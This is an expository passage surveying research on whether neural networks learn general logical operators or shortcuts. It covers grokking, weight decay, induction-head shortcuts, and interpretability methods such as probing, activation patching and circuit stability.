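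The theorem describes the solutions but not how training reaches them, and it covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It also explains little about a single XOR. The XOR of two bits has an average sensitivity of 2 even inside a string of a thousand bits, and transformers learn such functions well when the data include all four combinations of the two bits. Sensitivity explains failures on long chains of XOR or NOT better than it explains a failure to put NOT in front of OR.

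### The order in which parts of a task appear

Even with complete data, networks can learn a task in pieces. *Sequential Group Composition* analyses two-layer networks that receive a sequence of operations, such as permutations, and must output their combined effect. The theory splits this task into components called irreducible representations. For addition modulo a number, the components are waves of different frequencies. For permutations, the simplest useful component records only whether the permutation is odd or even, while larger ones record more about the objects' order.

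When the starting weights are close to zero, the network learns one component at a time. The loss stays flat while neurons slowly line up with the next component, then drops suddenly. The component with the highest score comes next, where

score = s^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2).

Here s is the component's strength in the input encoding, n is its dimension, and C is 1 or 2 depending on whether the component involves complex numbers. If all components are equally strong, the preference for simpler ones grows with sequence length. A one-dimensional component scores twice as high as a real two-dimensional one for sequences of three operations, and 16 times as high for sequences of nine.

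According to this theory, a network trained on permutations with such an encoding should learn whether a permutation is odd or even before it learns the full order. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that some of the language models they examined computed parity in their early layers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the theory covers two-layer networks with polynomial neurons and assumes that once a neuron aligns with a component, it stays aligned.

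The training data here contain every possible sequence, so an incomplete solution still produces errors, and the loss keeps driving the network to learn the rest. If the data had contained only cases that the first few components could handle correctly, the loss would have stopped driving the network to learn the rest once it had those components.

### When the general mechanism comes first

Shortcuts do not always have the early advantage. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task in which a trigger symbol appears twice and the network must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the sequence

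p r # g m s #

the trigger is #, and the answer is g. An *induction head*, an attention mechanism that finds the earlier occurrence of a symbol and copies what came next, solves this wherever the triggers are. But in all the training sequences, the number of symbols before the first trigger equalled the number between the answer and the second trigger. The answer was therefore always at the halfway position, (7 + 1)/2 = 4 in this example, and a network could ignore the trigger altogether. Given p # g r m s #, an induction head still answers g, while the positional shortcut answers r.

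Kawata and colleagues calculated what happens in the first training step. Each sequence strengthens both mechanisms, but the two signals add up differently. The positional signal for a sequence of seven symbols links position 7 to position 4, and a sequence of nine strengthens a separate link from 9 to 5. The copying signal is the same at every length, so it accumulates. The relative strength of the shortcut depends on

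R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the proportion of training sequences with gap ℓ. A single gap length gives R = 1. Equal numbers of sequences with gaps from 3 to 8 give R ≈ 0.27. Gaps from 1 to 6 are just as varied but give R ≈ 0.41, because short gaps produce stronger positional signals.

The researchers proved that the network learns the general mechanism when R is below a threshold and fails on some unfamiliar sequences when R is above a second threshold of similar size. Both thresholds fall in proportion to the number of different trigger symbols, because the copying signal is divided among them. The proof covers a one-layer transformer after one large step on each of its two weight matrices, and the network's input includes the identity of the preceding symbol. Three-layer transformers with ordinary training followed the same trend, but more gradually.

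The positional shortcut remained perfectly accurate on the training data however many gap lengths it included, because the two gaps were equal in every training example. Adding more gap lengths changed which solution grew faster. Training data can therefore steer a network towards a general mechanism even when the shortcut gets every training example right.

### Grokking in modular addition

A network that starts with the wrong solution may still learn a better one later. *Grokking* is a late, often sudden rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues discovered it in 2021 on small tasks such as modular addition, where a network is given two numbers a and b and must find the remainder when a + b is divided by some number p. The network first memorises the training sums and does badly on the others. Much later, with no new data, it gets the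 other sums right too. Nanda and colleagues later analysed such a network and found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them with trigonometric identities.

It is not obvious why anything should change once the training answers are correct. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to *weight decay*, a common training method that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. It has much the same effect as training on

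total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and α sets the strength of the decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network gets more confident in its correct answers, which requires larger output scores and usually larger weights. Weight decay pulls the other way. A circuit that produces large scores from small weights is better on both counts, and Varma and colleagues call it more *efficient*.

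Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 10 to reach a given confidence, while a general circuit needs only 6. With α = 1, their penalties are 50 and 18. Once the network starts to develop the general circuit, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. Otherwise the network would use it from the start. Varma and colleagues do not explain why it is slower.

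Their account predicts that memorising needs a smaller weight norm than computing addition, for the same output score, when the training set is very small, and a larger one when it is large, with a crossover in between. This is because each additional sum increases the norm needed to memorise, whereas a circuit that computes addition already handles the new sum. To measure the two norms, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric method. The weight norm needed for a given output score rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others.

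The researchers then took networks that had learned addition perfectly and continued training them on only part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to almost zero. This threshold was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. Longer training can therefore replace a general circuit with memorised answers, even though the general circuit makes no errors. This *ungrokking* is the strongest evidence for the account.

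### Does the weight norm cause grokking?

Later experiments confirm that weight decay has a large effect on the timing. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths on addition modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average training step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
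| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Within the range where grokking occurs, stronger weight decay makes it happen sooner. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) finds that the time needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of each training step) multiplied by the weight decay, so doubling either one halves the time. These settings matter more than the type of network. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers seemed slower to grok than simple feed-forward networks mostly because researchers had trained them with different settings.

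To test whether shrinking weights cause the rise in accuracy or only accompany it, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the weight norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first found the norm at which a feed-forward network normally groks, then trained identical copies while rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks grokked at every norm tested, but the time needed grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ) for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled that time. This relationship changed in a transformer with layer normalisation, which makes the output less dependent on the overall size of the weights.

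Other experiments show that grokking does not require the weights to shrink. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm increased throughout training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that grokking depends on the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. An update of a given size is relatively larger when the weights are smaller, so weight decay would speed up grokking even if it did not favor one circuit over another.

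Weight decay may also help by keeping output scores small enough to avoid harmful rounding errors. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that without weight decay, grokking sometimes begins and then stops abruptly, because the scores have become so large that rounding errors set the gradient to zero for many examples. Rounding errors could therefore explain some cases where a network seems permanently stuck on memorising.

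Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking also happens without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar built-in preference for efficient circuits. That is plausible, and update size alone can't easily explain ungrokking, in which the network switches away from a solution that already works. The evidence supports circuit efficiency as a reason why the network ends up with one circuit rather than the other under weight decay, but gives weaker support for it as a general theory of when the switch happens.

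Grokking, a late rise in test performance, does not require two circuits. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty on large weights. Grokking alone therefore does not prove that a network has replaced a shortcut with an operator.

### Late generalisation that stops short

In modular addition, the test sums come from the same table as the training sums, so a network that gets them right has passed an in-distribution test. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) added a harder test in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained eight-layer transformers on single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", together with combinations such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The actual facts were about 40,000 random links between 2,000 made-up entities.

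The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations was at most 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, that accuracy was almost perfect. The researchers had also set aside 5% of the single facts, which appeared in training only on their own. Accuracy on combinations of these facts was still zero after two million steps.

Activation patching revealed a circuit that explains both results. The trained network looks up the first fact in its lower layers, which gives Michelle, and the second fact in its upper layers, which gives 1964. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up. Training never used the set-aside facts as the second step of a combination, so storing copies of them in the upper layers would not have lowered the training loss.

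The network nevertheless switched from memorising to the two-step circuit because memorising requires storing more items. The experiment had 7.2 training combinations for each single fact available for combining, or about 274,000 combinations in total. Memorising everything means storing some 314,000 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most 80,000, two copies of each single fact. Wang and colleagues found that the switch came sooner when there were more combinations per fact. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not bring the switch forward in this way. This is compatible with the crossover in modular addition, where adding sums also increases the number of examples per number.

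The same weight decay also discourages a fully general solution, because copying the set-aside facts into the upper layers would make the weights larger without improving any training answer. Sharing one copy between both steps would keep the weights smaller still, but an ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer and cannot reuse them.

Wang and colleagues' transformers avoided this problem on a second task. The network learned attributes such as people's ages and had to say which of two people was younger. It can look up both ages in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, it could also compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison. The learned rule applied to every fact in this task but not in the first because the tasks differed in where the network had to store the facts.

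### Are shortcuts simpler?

Researchers often say that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts are simpler. This is true by some measures and false by others. Compare the parity of 10 bits with a typical random function, made by filling in all 1,024 rows of its truth table with coin flips:

| Measure | Parity of 10 bits | Typical random function of 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 10 | usually 10 |
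| Average sensitivity | 10 | about 5 |
| Shortest description | one short instruction: flip at every 1 | about 1,024 bits |

Parity is the more complicated of the two when measured by sensitivity, and no function of 10 bits is more sensitive, but it is among the simplest when measured by description length. A transformer's difficulty with parity therefore reflects a preference for low sensitivity and degree, not for short rules. Discussing their own finding, Abbe and colleagues doubt that low degree is the right kind of simplicity for reasoning, and suggest that a preference for symmetry or short descriptions might often suit it better.

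In some networks, small weights correspond to short descriptions. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed number of digits. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. Musat proves that the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a transformer can compute the function, in units set by the precision, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. A short general rule therefore needs a smaller sum of squared weights in these networks than a long list of answers.

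That result describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent may never find. It also depends on repeating a layer. The rule "flip at every 1" is short because a program can apply it repeatedly. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers with different weights, so it would need a new copy of the rule for each. The simplest solution therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

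Whether longer training replaces the shortcut also depends on how many cases there are to store. For two variables, an operator's complete truth table has only four rows, so memorising the table is the same as learning the operator. The formulas that Langedijk and colleagues used have only four binary operators, and a separate form of negation for each may not require much more total weight than one general NOT. If training also leaves out NOT before OR, weight decay does not favour adding the missing form. An experiment could test this explanation by increasing the number of operators that follow NOT in training while always leaving one out. If the explanation is right, a general NOT should become more likely as the number grows.

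## How can looking inside a network tell an operator from a shortcut?

Researchers can look inside a network to check whether it computes the intermediate values that an operator needs and whether its answers depend on them. If they can work out the whole procedure, they can also predict which new inputs the network will get wrong. They often cannot determine these things from accuracy alone. For example, the transformers that failed on NOT before OR may have learned a separate negation for each operator, or a reusable one that received the wrong input, and their answers fit both explanations.

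### Four methods on one formula

Suppose a network gives the right value of NOT (a OR b) for all four settings of a and b. It might compute a OR b and then apply a *general NOT* to the result. Or it might treat the whole formula as one case, like the table network in the earlier example, using a *fused unit* that responds only when a and b are both 0.

Probing is the easiest method to apply, but also the easiest to misread. A probe for a OR b would succeed in the network with the general NOT, which computes a OR b as an intermediate step. It would also succeed in the network with the fused unit, because that unit outputs the opposite of a OR b and the probe only has to reverse it. It could even succeed on the raw input, by adding a and b. XOR is a better target because no weighted sum of two bits separates the cases where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0, so it was informative that probes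 of the cellular automaton networks read XOR far better after the second layer than after the first. Even so, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

Ablation means removing a component, or fixing its activation at zero or at its average, to see what the network loses. If removing one component ruins NOT a, NOT (a AND b) and NOT (a OR b) but leaves a OR b intact, the three negations share that component. Removing the fused unit would ruin only NOT (a OR b). Researchers can learn from this which formulas need the component, but not what it computes. A component can also look dispensable even though the intact network relies on it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work in which backup attention heads took over when researchers removed the main ones.

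With activation patching, researchers can replace the argument of NOT with one from a different formula. For example, when a is 1 and b is 0, a OR b is 1 but a AND b is 0. Researchers can run the network on NOT (a OR b) and NOT (a AND b) with these inputs, then copy the activation that should hold the value of a AND b from the second run into the first.

| Run with a = 1, b = 0 | Value of the argument | Answer |
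|---|---|---|
| NOT (a OR b) | 1 | 0 |
| NOT (a AND b) | 0 | 1 |
| NOT (a OR b) after patching, with a general NOT | 0 | 1 |
| NOT (a OR b) after patching, with a fused unit | 0 | 0 |

A general NOT flips the new value. The fused unit takes its input from a and b, which are the same in both runs, so its answer does not change. Patching therefore tests whether the network uses a value as well as whether the value is present, but researchers have to choose the right activation. If they copy one that the general NOT does not take as input, the answer will stay at 0 and they may wrongly conclude that the network has no general NOT. If the activation also carries the final answer, the output will change whether or not there is a general NOT.

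The most thorough method is reconstruction, in which researchers write down the network's procedure as a program and compare the program with the network. For the general NOT, the program is "find the value of the argument and flip it", and for the fused unit it is "answer 1 if both variables are 0". The programs agree on NOT (a OR b) but not on NOT (a XOR b). A network that reuses its fused unit for NOT (a XOR b) will be right for three settings of a and b and wrong when both are 1. Researchers can test their account by running the network on that case.

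### Shortcuts that predict new errors

Evaluating a logical formula is an example of *structural recursion*, in which a rule handles a structure by applying itself to a smaller part. To evaluate NOT F, for example, the rule must first evaluate F. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to imitate such recursive functions from input-output examples.

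A general operator can add 1 to any binary number by repeating one rule. If the number ends in 0, the rule changes that digit to 1. If it ends in 1, the rule changes that digit to 0 and then adds 1 to the rest of the number in the same way. The number 1011 therefore becomes 1100 after three applications of the rule. A shortcut might handle only the endings that were common in training.

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues reconstructed the shortcut algorithms that their networks had learned, and for one function they could correctly predict 91% of the cases in which the network failed. Successful predictions like these are the strongest kind of evidence that looking inside a network can provide. A researcher who explains only the answers a network has already given can choose among many components and descriptions, and some combination will usually fit. An explanation is much less likely to fit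 by accident if it can be used to predict which inputs the network will fail on. Gao and colleagues similarly used their circuit for nested lists to predict correctly that the network would have trouble with long lists.

The 91% figure covers only one function, and about one failure in eleven had some other cause. The figure also needs a check for false alarms, since an account that predicted failure on every input would correctly predict every actual failure.

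### A logic circuit in small and large models

*A Implies B* (2024) compares small transformers trained from scratch on a logic problem with pretrained language models that solve a shorter version of it. A typical short problem has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true, and a question about C. The model must first state the fact that settles the question, here "A is true", and then complete the proof. A question about E would use the other rule, which has no logical operator. The analysis concentrates on the first word of the answer because the model must find the relevant rule, look up the facts and choose between them to get that word right, without writing any intermediate steps.

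The small network has three attention layers with three heads each and no feed-forward layers. It was the smallest design to reach 100% accuracy on new problems, where an answer counted as correct only if every token matched. The second layer adds a signal at the position of the question's variable, showing which of the two rule chains the question is about. The third layer puts over 90% of its attention on that position when the question is about the chain without an operator, but less than 5% when it is about the chain with AND or OR, in which case it attends to the rules and facts instead.

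To test whether the signal causes this switch, the researchers averaged the second layer's output over 1,000 questions about the plain chain. When they subtracted this average from the same layer's output in 500 new problems of that kind, the network gave the correct first fact for the operator chain instead. Adding the average to that layer's output on questions about the operator chain also shifted the third layer's attention as expected, but the network gave the correct fact for the plain chain less than 10% of the time. The signal therefore controls which position the third layer reads the answer from, but the earlier layers had presumably never placed the plain chain's fact there.

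A probe supported this account. After the second layer, it could read the first fact of the plain chain with over 97% accuracy on new problems. For the operator chain, the same kind of probe at the same layer was only about 27% accurate on new problems, despite reaching 94% on its training examples. This comparison makes the first result more convincing because it shows that the probe could not compute just any answer by itself.

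For the operator chain, the first two layers tend to pass on the true facts when the operator is OR and the false ones when it is AND. The third layer then makes the final choice. This makes sense because one true argument is enough to make an OR true, and one false argument is enough to make an AND false. But it isn't evidence of a general operator, because the test problems had the same form as the training problems. A network that could only select a decisive fact from two candidates would also pass these tests.

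The pretrained models turned out to be more orderly. In Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, the researchers found 13 attention heads in four groups:

1. *Rule-locating heads* find the rule that the question is about.
2. *Mover heads* carry that information to the position where the answer begins.
3. *Fact-processing heads* look up the relevant facts.
4. *Decision heads* select the fact to state first.

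The researchers found these heads by changing only the variable in the question and patching each head's activation between the two versions. As a check, they then let the 13 heads work normally and fixed all the others at their activations from the changed question. In the table, 1 means the model prefers the right fact as strongly as usual, and −1 means it prefers the answer to the changed question by the same amount.

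| Heads working normally | Preference for the right fact |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except the mover heads | −0.40 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except the decision heads | −1.11 |
| None | −1.00 |

The 13 heads are therefore nearly sufficient, and all four groups are necessary. The researchers did further patching to test what individual groups do. When they swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, the rule-locating heads' activations had the largest effect, as expected if those heads find a rule by its position.

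The evidence for logical operators is thinner. Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time, but the researchers studied it only on problems with OR, so its circuit might be specific to OR. Gemma-2-27B had to handle both AND and OR, and it had additional heads that attended to the words "and" and "or". Replacing these heads' activations with those from a problem with the other operator shifted the model's answer. This shows that the larger model uses the operator to choose its answer, though only in problems with two arguments.

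The comparison is also a reason for caution in using small networks to predict large ones. The small network had already worked out part of the answer in its middle layers and mixed several steps together, so the researchers expected the same of pretrained models. Those models instead did most of the computation after reading the question, with separate heads for separate steps. The two kinds of model differ in training as well as size, so either could explain the difference.

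### An exact method that checks every case

A reconstruction needs some standard for deciding whether it is good enough. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose one and apply it to a small transformer that solves a logic problem. In the 2-SAT problem, a formula is a list of clauses joined by AND, and each clause joins two variables or negated variables with OR, as in

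(x₀ OR x₁) AND (x₁ OR NOT x₂).

Palumbo and colleagues studied a two-layer network trained to determine whether any assignment of truth values makes a formula true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of new ones. The researchers found that the first layer splits the formula into clauses and the second checks the possible assignments in parallel. This is feasible even for a small network because five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 assignments.

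This method carries out the intended logic on formulas of the trained size, so it is a computational shortcut rather than a statistical one. It scales poorly because each new variable doubles the number of assignments, and 20 variables have more than a million. A network using this method would need to be far larger to solve formulas of that size, even though ordinary 2-SAT algorithms solve them quickly.

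Palumbo and colleagues judge an explanation by four axioms. These use a decoder, which turns the network's activations into symbols such as truth values, and an encoder, which turns symbols back into activations. For NOT (a OR b), the explanation could have two steps, "compute a OR b" and "flip the result". The axioms require the following to hold for nearly all inputs:

- **Prefix equivalence.** After each step, the decoded activations match what the explanation has calculated from the original input.
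- **Component equivalence.** Given the decoded activations before a step, the explanation correctly predicts the decoded activations after it.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Replacing everything up to a given step with the explanation leaves the network's answer unchanged.
- **Component replaceability.** Replacing a single step with the explanation leaves the answer unchanged.

In symbols, the last axiom is

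Pr[t(x) = rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε,

where t(x) is the network's answer, sᵢ₋₁(x) its activations before step i, α the decoder, hᵢ the explanation's version of the step, γ the encoder and rᵢ the rest of the network. The permitted error rate is ε. Researchers can estimate it by counting mismatches on test inputs, and they do not need to know the correct answers.

The prefix axioms matter because small errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition tested individual components but not how their errors build up.

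An explanation can pass all four axioms even if the network has not learned a general operator. If the only formula tested is NOT (a OR b), the explanation "compute a OR b, then flip the result" would pass even for the network with the fused unit. The decoder could itself compute a OR b from the activations for a and b. The encoder could then turn the value 1 back into activations for a = 1 and b = 0, from which the fused unit gives the right answer. To rule this out, the test inputs would have to include other negated formulas, and the same decoder and encoder would have to be used for every argument of NOT. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and this example suggests that the choice of inputs matters as much as the axioms do.

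### Negation and a shortcut in the same model

A network can contain the right computation and still give a wrong answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared each model's score for a correct continuation, such as "mammal", with its score for one that would be correct without the "not", such as "frog". The models were right on 92% to 97% of prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of prompts with it.

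Zhou and colleagues define *sensitivity* as the proportion of prompt pairs in which adding "not" shifts the model's scores toward the right answer, even if the wrong answer still scores higher. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every model, so the models responded to the negation, but often too weakly to change the answer.

The researchers suspected that some attention heads were promoting words associated with the negated concept. To test this, they disabled attention from a chosen layer onward by letting the position that predicts the next word attend only to itself and the first token, which holds no useful information. The table gives percentage accuracy on negated prompts, with the best starting layer for each model.

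| Model | Complete model | Later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 68.7 |

Every model improved after the researchers removed part of it, which is hard to explain unless that part was making the correct answer less likely. The improvement is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure it.

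They also traced the negation circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. By the fourth layer, a classifier could tell from the activations at the word "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. Around layer 14, attention carried information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, whereas disabling it around layer 17, where the shortcut is, raised accuracy.

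The model could process "not gas" either by lowering the scores of gases or by building a representation of the alternative. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both. They converted the attention outputs into scores for words and used another language model to judge the results. In more than 80% of examples, at least one of the most promoted words fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, at least one of the most suppressed words related to the negated concept. The 80% comes from a lenient test, since one suitable word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough. The better evidence is that two different methods agree, since suitable words were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage.

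The circuit that handles negation correctly is the closest these models come to a logical operator, but it is less exact than a logical NOT. A truth value has only one opposite, while "not an amphibian" leaves many animals, and the model must pick out the plausible ones. Its accuracy after the intervention is also only about two-thirds, well short of a rule that always works. A small network that scores near 50% on a negation test could have no negation circuit at all, or it could have one that a shortcut often outweighs. In the second case, a fix would have to weaken the shortcut.

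### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Each of these accounts picks out one circuit, but a different circuit might explain the same behaviour equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that Méloux and others showed this in 2025 by enumerating every candidate explanation of some very small networks. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

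A 2026 series of posts examines a network that computes XOR using two hidden layers of two neurons each. The network is small enough for the researchers to try every subcircuit, meaning every way of keeping some neurons and connections and removing the rest. Several subcircuits gave the correct output for all four inputs. None clearly outperformed the others when the researchers added noise to the inputs or made them ten times larger.

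Changing the activations inside the network helped a little. *Poking and editing the circuits* compared the effects of changing a neuron's value in the full network and in each of the two leading subcircuits. One subcircuit followed the full network slightly more closely. But extreme changes to neurons outside either subcircuit also altered the network's behaviour, which should not have happened if the explanation were complete.

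*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that several subcircuits could restore the correct output when the researchers patched them into a run on a different input, and several could disrupt it. The candidates differed only when the researchers tested the remaining neurons, including whether those could produce the behaviour without the subcircuit. One set of neurons then scored highest, but versions of that subcircuit with the same neurons and different connections had identical scores, so the tests could not identify the connections.

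Larger models have even more candidate circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. The number of possible sets of connections grows so quickly with model size that some very different sets must produce almost the same final scores. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, these small differences in score do not change the answer.

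How much this matters depends on what the candidates do with other inputs. In the XOR network, the four inputs are the whole truth table, so every subcircuit that gets all four right computes XOR, and researchers can use any of them to decide whether the network has the operator. The choice between the general NOT and the fused unit matters more, because they agree on NOT (a OR b) but disagree on other negations.

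Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how to separate these two situations. They studied a task in which a language model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. Using tokens that ranged from rare to common, they extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The circuits for rare tokens had different connections from those for common tokens, which could mean that the models copy the two kinds of token by different methods.

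The researchers then ran the circuits on one another's inputs. Connections found only with tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits were different samples of the same mechanism. The result depended on keeping only the selected connections. When the researchers instead kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points, which hid the differences between circuits.

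To check that this approach can detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The network had to copy a token from its input after one cue, and ignore the input and answer from a memorised table after the other. Ablation confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. The approach then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. This difference is close to the one between an operator and a table of answers, which suggests that researchers can tell those two apart even when many circuits are possible.

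### Comparing circuits across subtasks

Another reply to the objection is to stop looking for the one true circuit and to ask whether a network uses its components consistently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits. For each subtask, he measures the importance of every connection e as

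c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)],

the average change in a performance measure L when he removes that connection from the model M. He then ranks the connections by importance and calculates how well the rankings for two subtasks agree. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. A model is *circuit stable* if the average correlation stays above a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

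Sun first tested Gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion weights, on 64 addition subtasks, with one to eight digits in each number. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers does not change their sum. Accuracy also depended on the order, since the model solved 70% of problems with a six-digit number first and a two-digit number second, but only 47% when the two-digit number came first.

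His second test used logical expressions and phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only NOT and a truth value cannot change its value. But the important connections differed significantly between expressions with and without brackets, and adding brackets reduced accuracy by 40%. A model with a general NOT should not have been so sensitive to notation.

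The results for expressions with AND or OR are harder to interpret. The connections also differed between bracketed and unbracketed versions of these expressions, but accuracy was much steadier. Sun considers the difference appropriate here because brackets can change the order of operations. For example, NOT (True AND False) is true, but (NOT True) AND False is false. This argument is reasonable, but it means that the same measurement counts as a fault in one case and a merit in the other. The measurement can't show which subtasks should share a circuit, so someone must already know that to interpret it.

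Low stability does not prove that a model uses different methods either, because two different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. Sun acknowledges this possibility, and Makou and colleagues later found it in their copying task. High stability does not prove that a model has learned a general operator. A network that finds parity by counting might use the same attention heads and feed-forward layer for every familiar length, and still fail once the count exceeds the largest in its table. Stability also depends on the level of detail at which circuits are described. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined six tasks, including Boolean logic, and found that circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent within a task but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example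 to example.

Stability is therefore most useful for finding subtasks to examine more closely with a transfer test. That test could help explain the failures on NOT before OR. Researchers could find the activations that carry the effect of NOT in a formula with AND, which the network negates correctly, and patch them into a formula with OR. If the network then treated the OR as negated, it would have a reusable negation that normally fails to reach the OR. If it did not, separate negations for AND and OR would become the more likely explanation, provided that the researchers had patched the right activations.

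## Does changing the format expose or prevent shortcuts?

Changing the format can expose a shortcut in a trained network, and varying the format during training can prevent one, but only if the shortcut depends on the feature that varies. A network that relies on variable names will fail when the names change, and varying the names during training keeps a network from learning to rely on them. A network with a separate NOT for each operator may still handle new names correctly, in which case changing the names would not expose or prevent its shortcut.

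### Changes that keep the logic

At least four kinds of change leave the logical content of a formula alone:

| Change | NOT (a OR b) becomes | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables | NOT (c OR e) | The network has tied the rule to particular variables |
| Swap the arguments | NOT (b OR a) | The answer depends on which argument comes first |
| Use a new operator symbol | NOT (a # b), where the input defines # as OR | The network relies on the familiar symbol and does not use the definition |
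| Use another notation | NOT, OR, a, b | The network finds arguments by their usual positions |

If a network outputs a truth value, none of these changes should affect that value. If it outputs an assignment, renaming a to c in the formula must also rename a to c in the answer.

A network cannot infer what a new symbol such as # means unless the input defines it or gives worked examples, so failing a test that provides neither is no evidence about the network's operators. Even with that information, a network that has a general OR may fail because it sends the wrong arguments to that operator when the notation changes.

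### Lopsided formulas

Langedijk and colleagues started from a dataset in which an operator's left argument averaged 2.7 symbols and its right argument 5.5. They tested networks on mirrored versions of the formulas and trained a transformer on balanced data, which they made by swapping arguments at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Training data | Original formulas | Mirrored formulas | Longer formulas |
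|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Lopsided | 94.5 | 56.6 | 73.7 |
| Transformer with tree positions | Lopsided | 93.7 | 68.5 | 80.3 |
| Ordinary transformer | Balanced | 94.5 | 94.6 | 67.9 |

On mirrored formulas, the ordinary transformer trained on lopsided data did little better than choosing every variable's value at random, which would be right about half the time. The transformer with tree positions lost 25 percentage points, even though its input gave each symbol's exact place in the formula. Deep positions on the left were probably too rare in the training data for the network to learn to use them.

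Random swapping removed the problem without reducing accuracy on the original formulas. It also revealed a flaw in the length test. The longer formulas also leaned to the right, and the ordinary transformer did better on them after lopsided training than after balanced training. Part of that advantage probably came from the formulas' familiar shape rather than a better ability to handle length.

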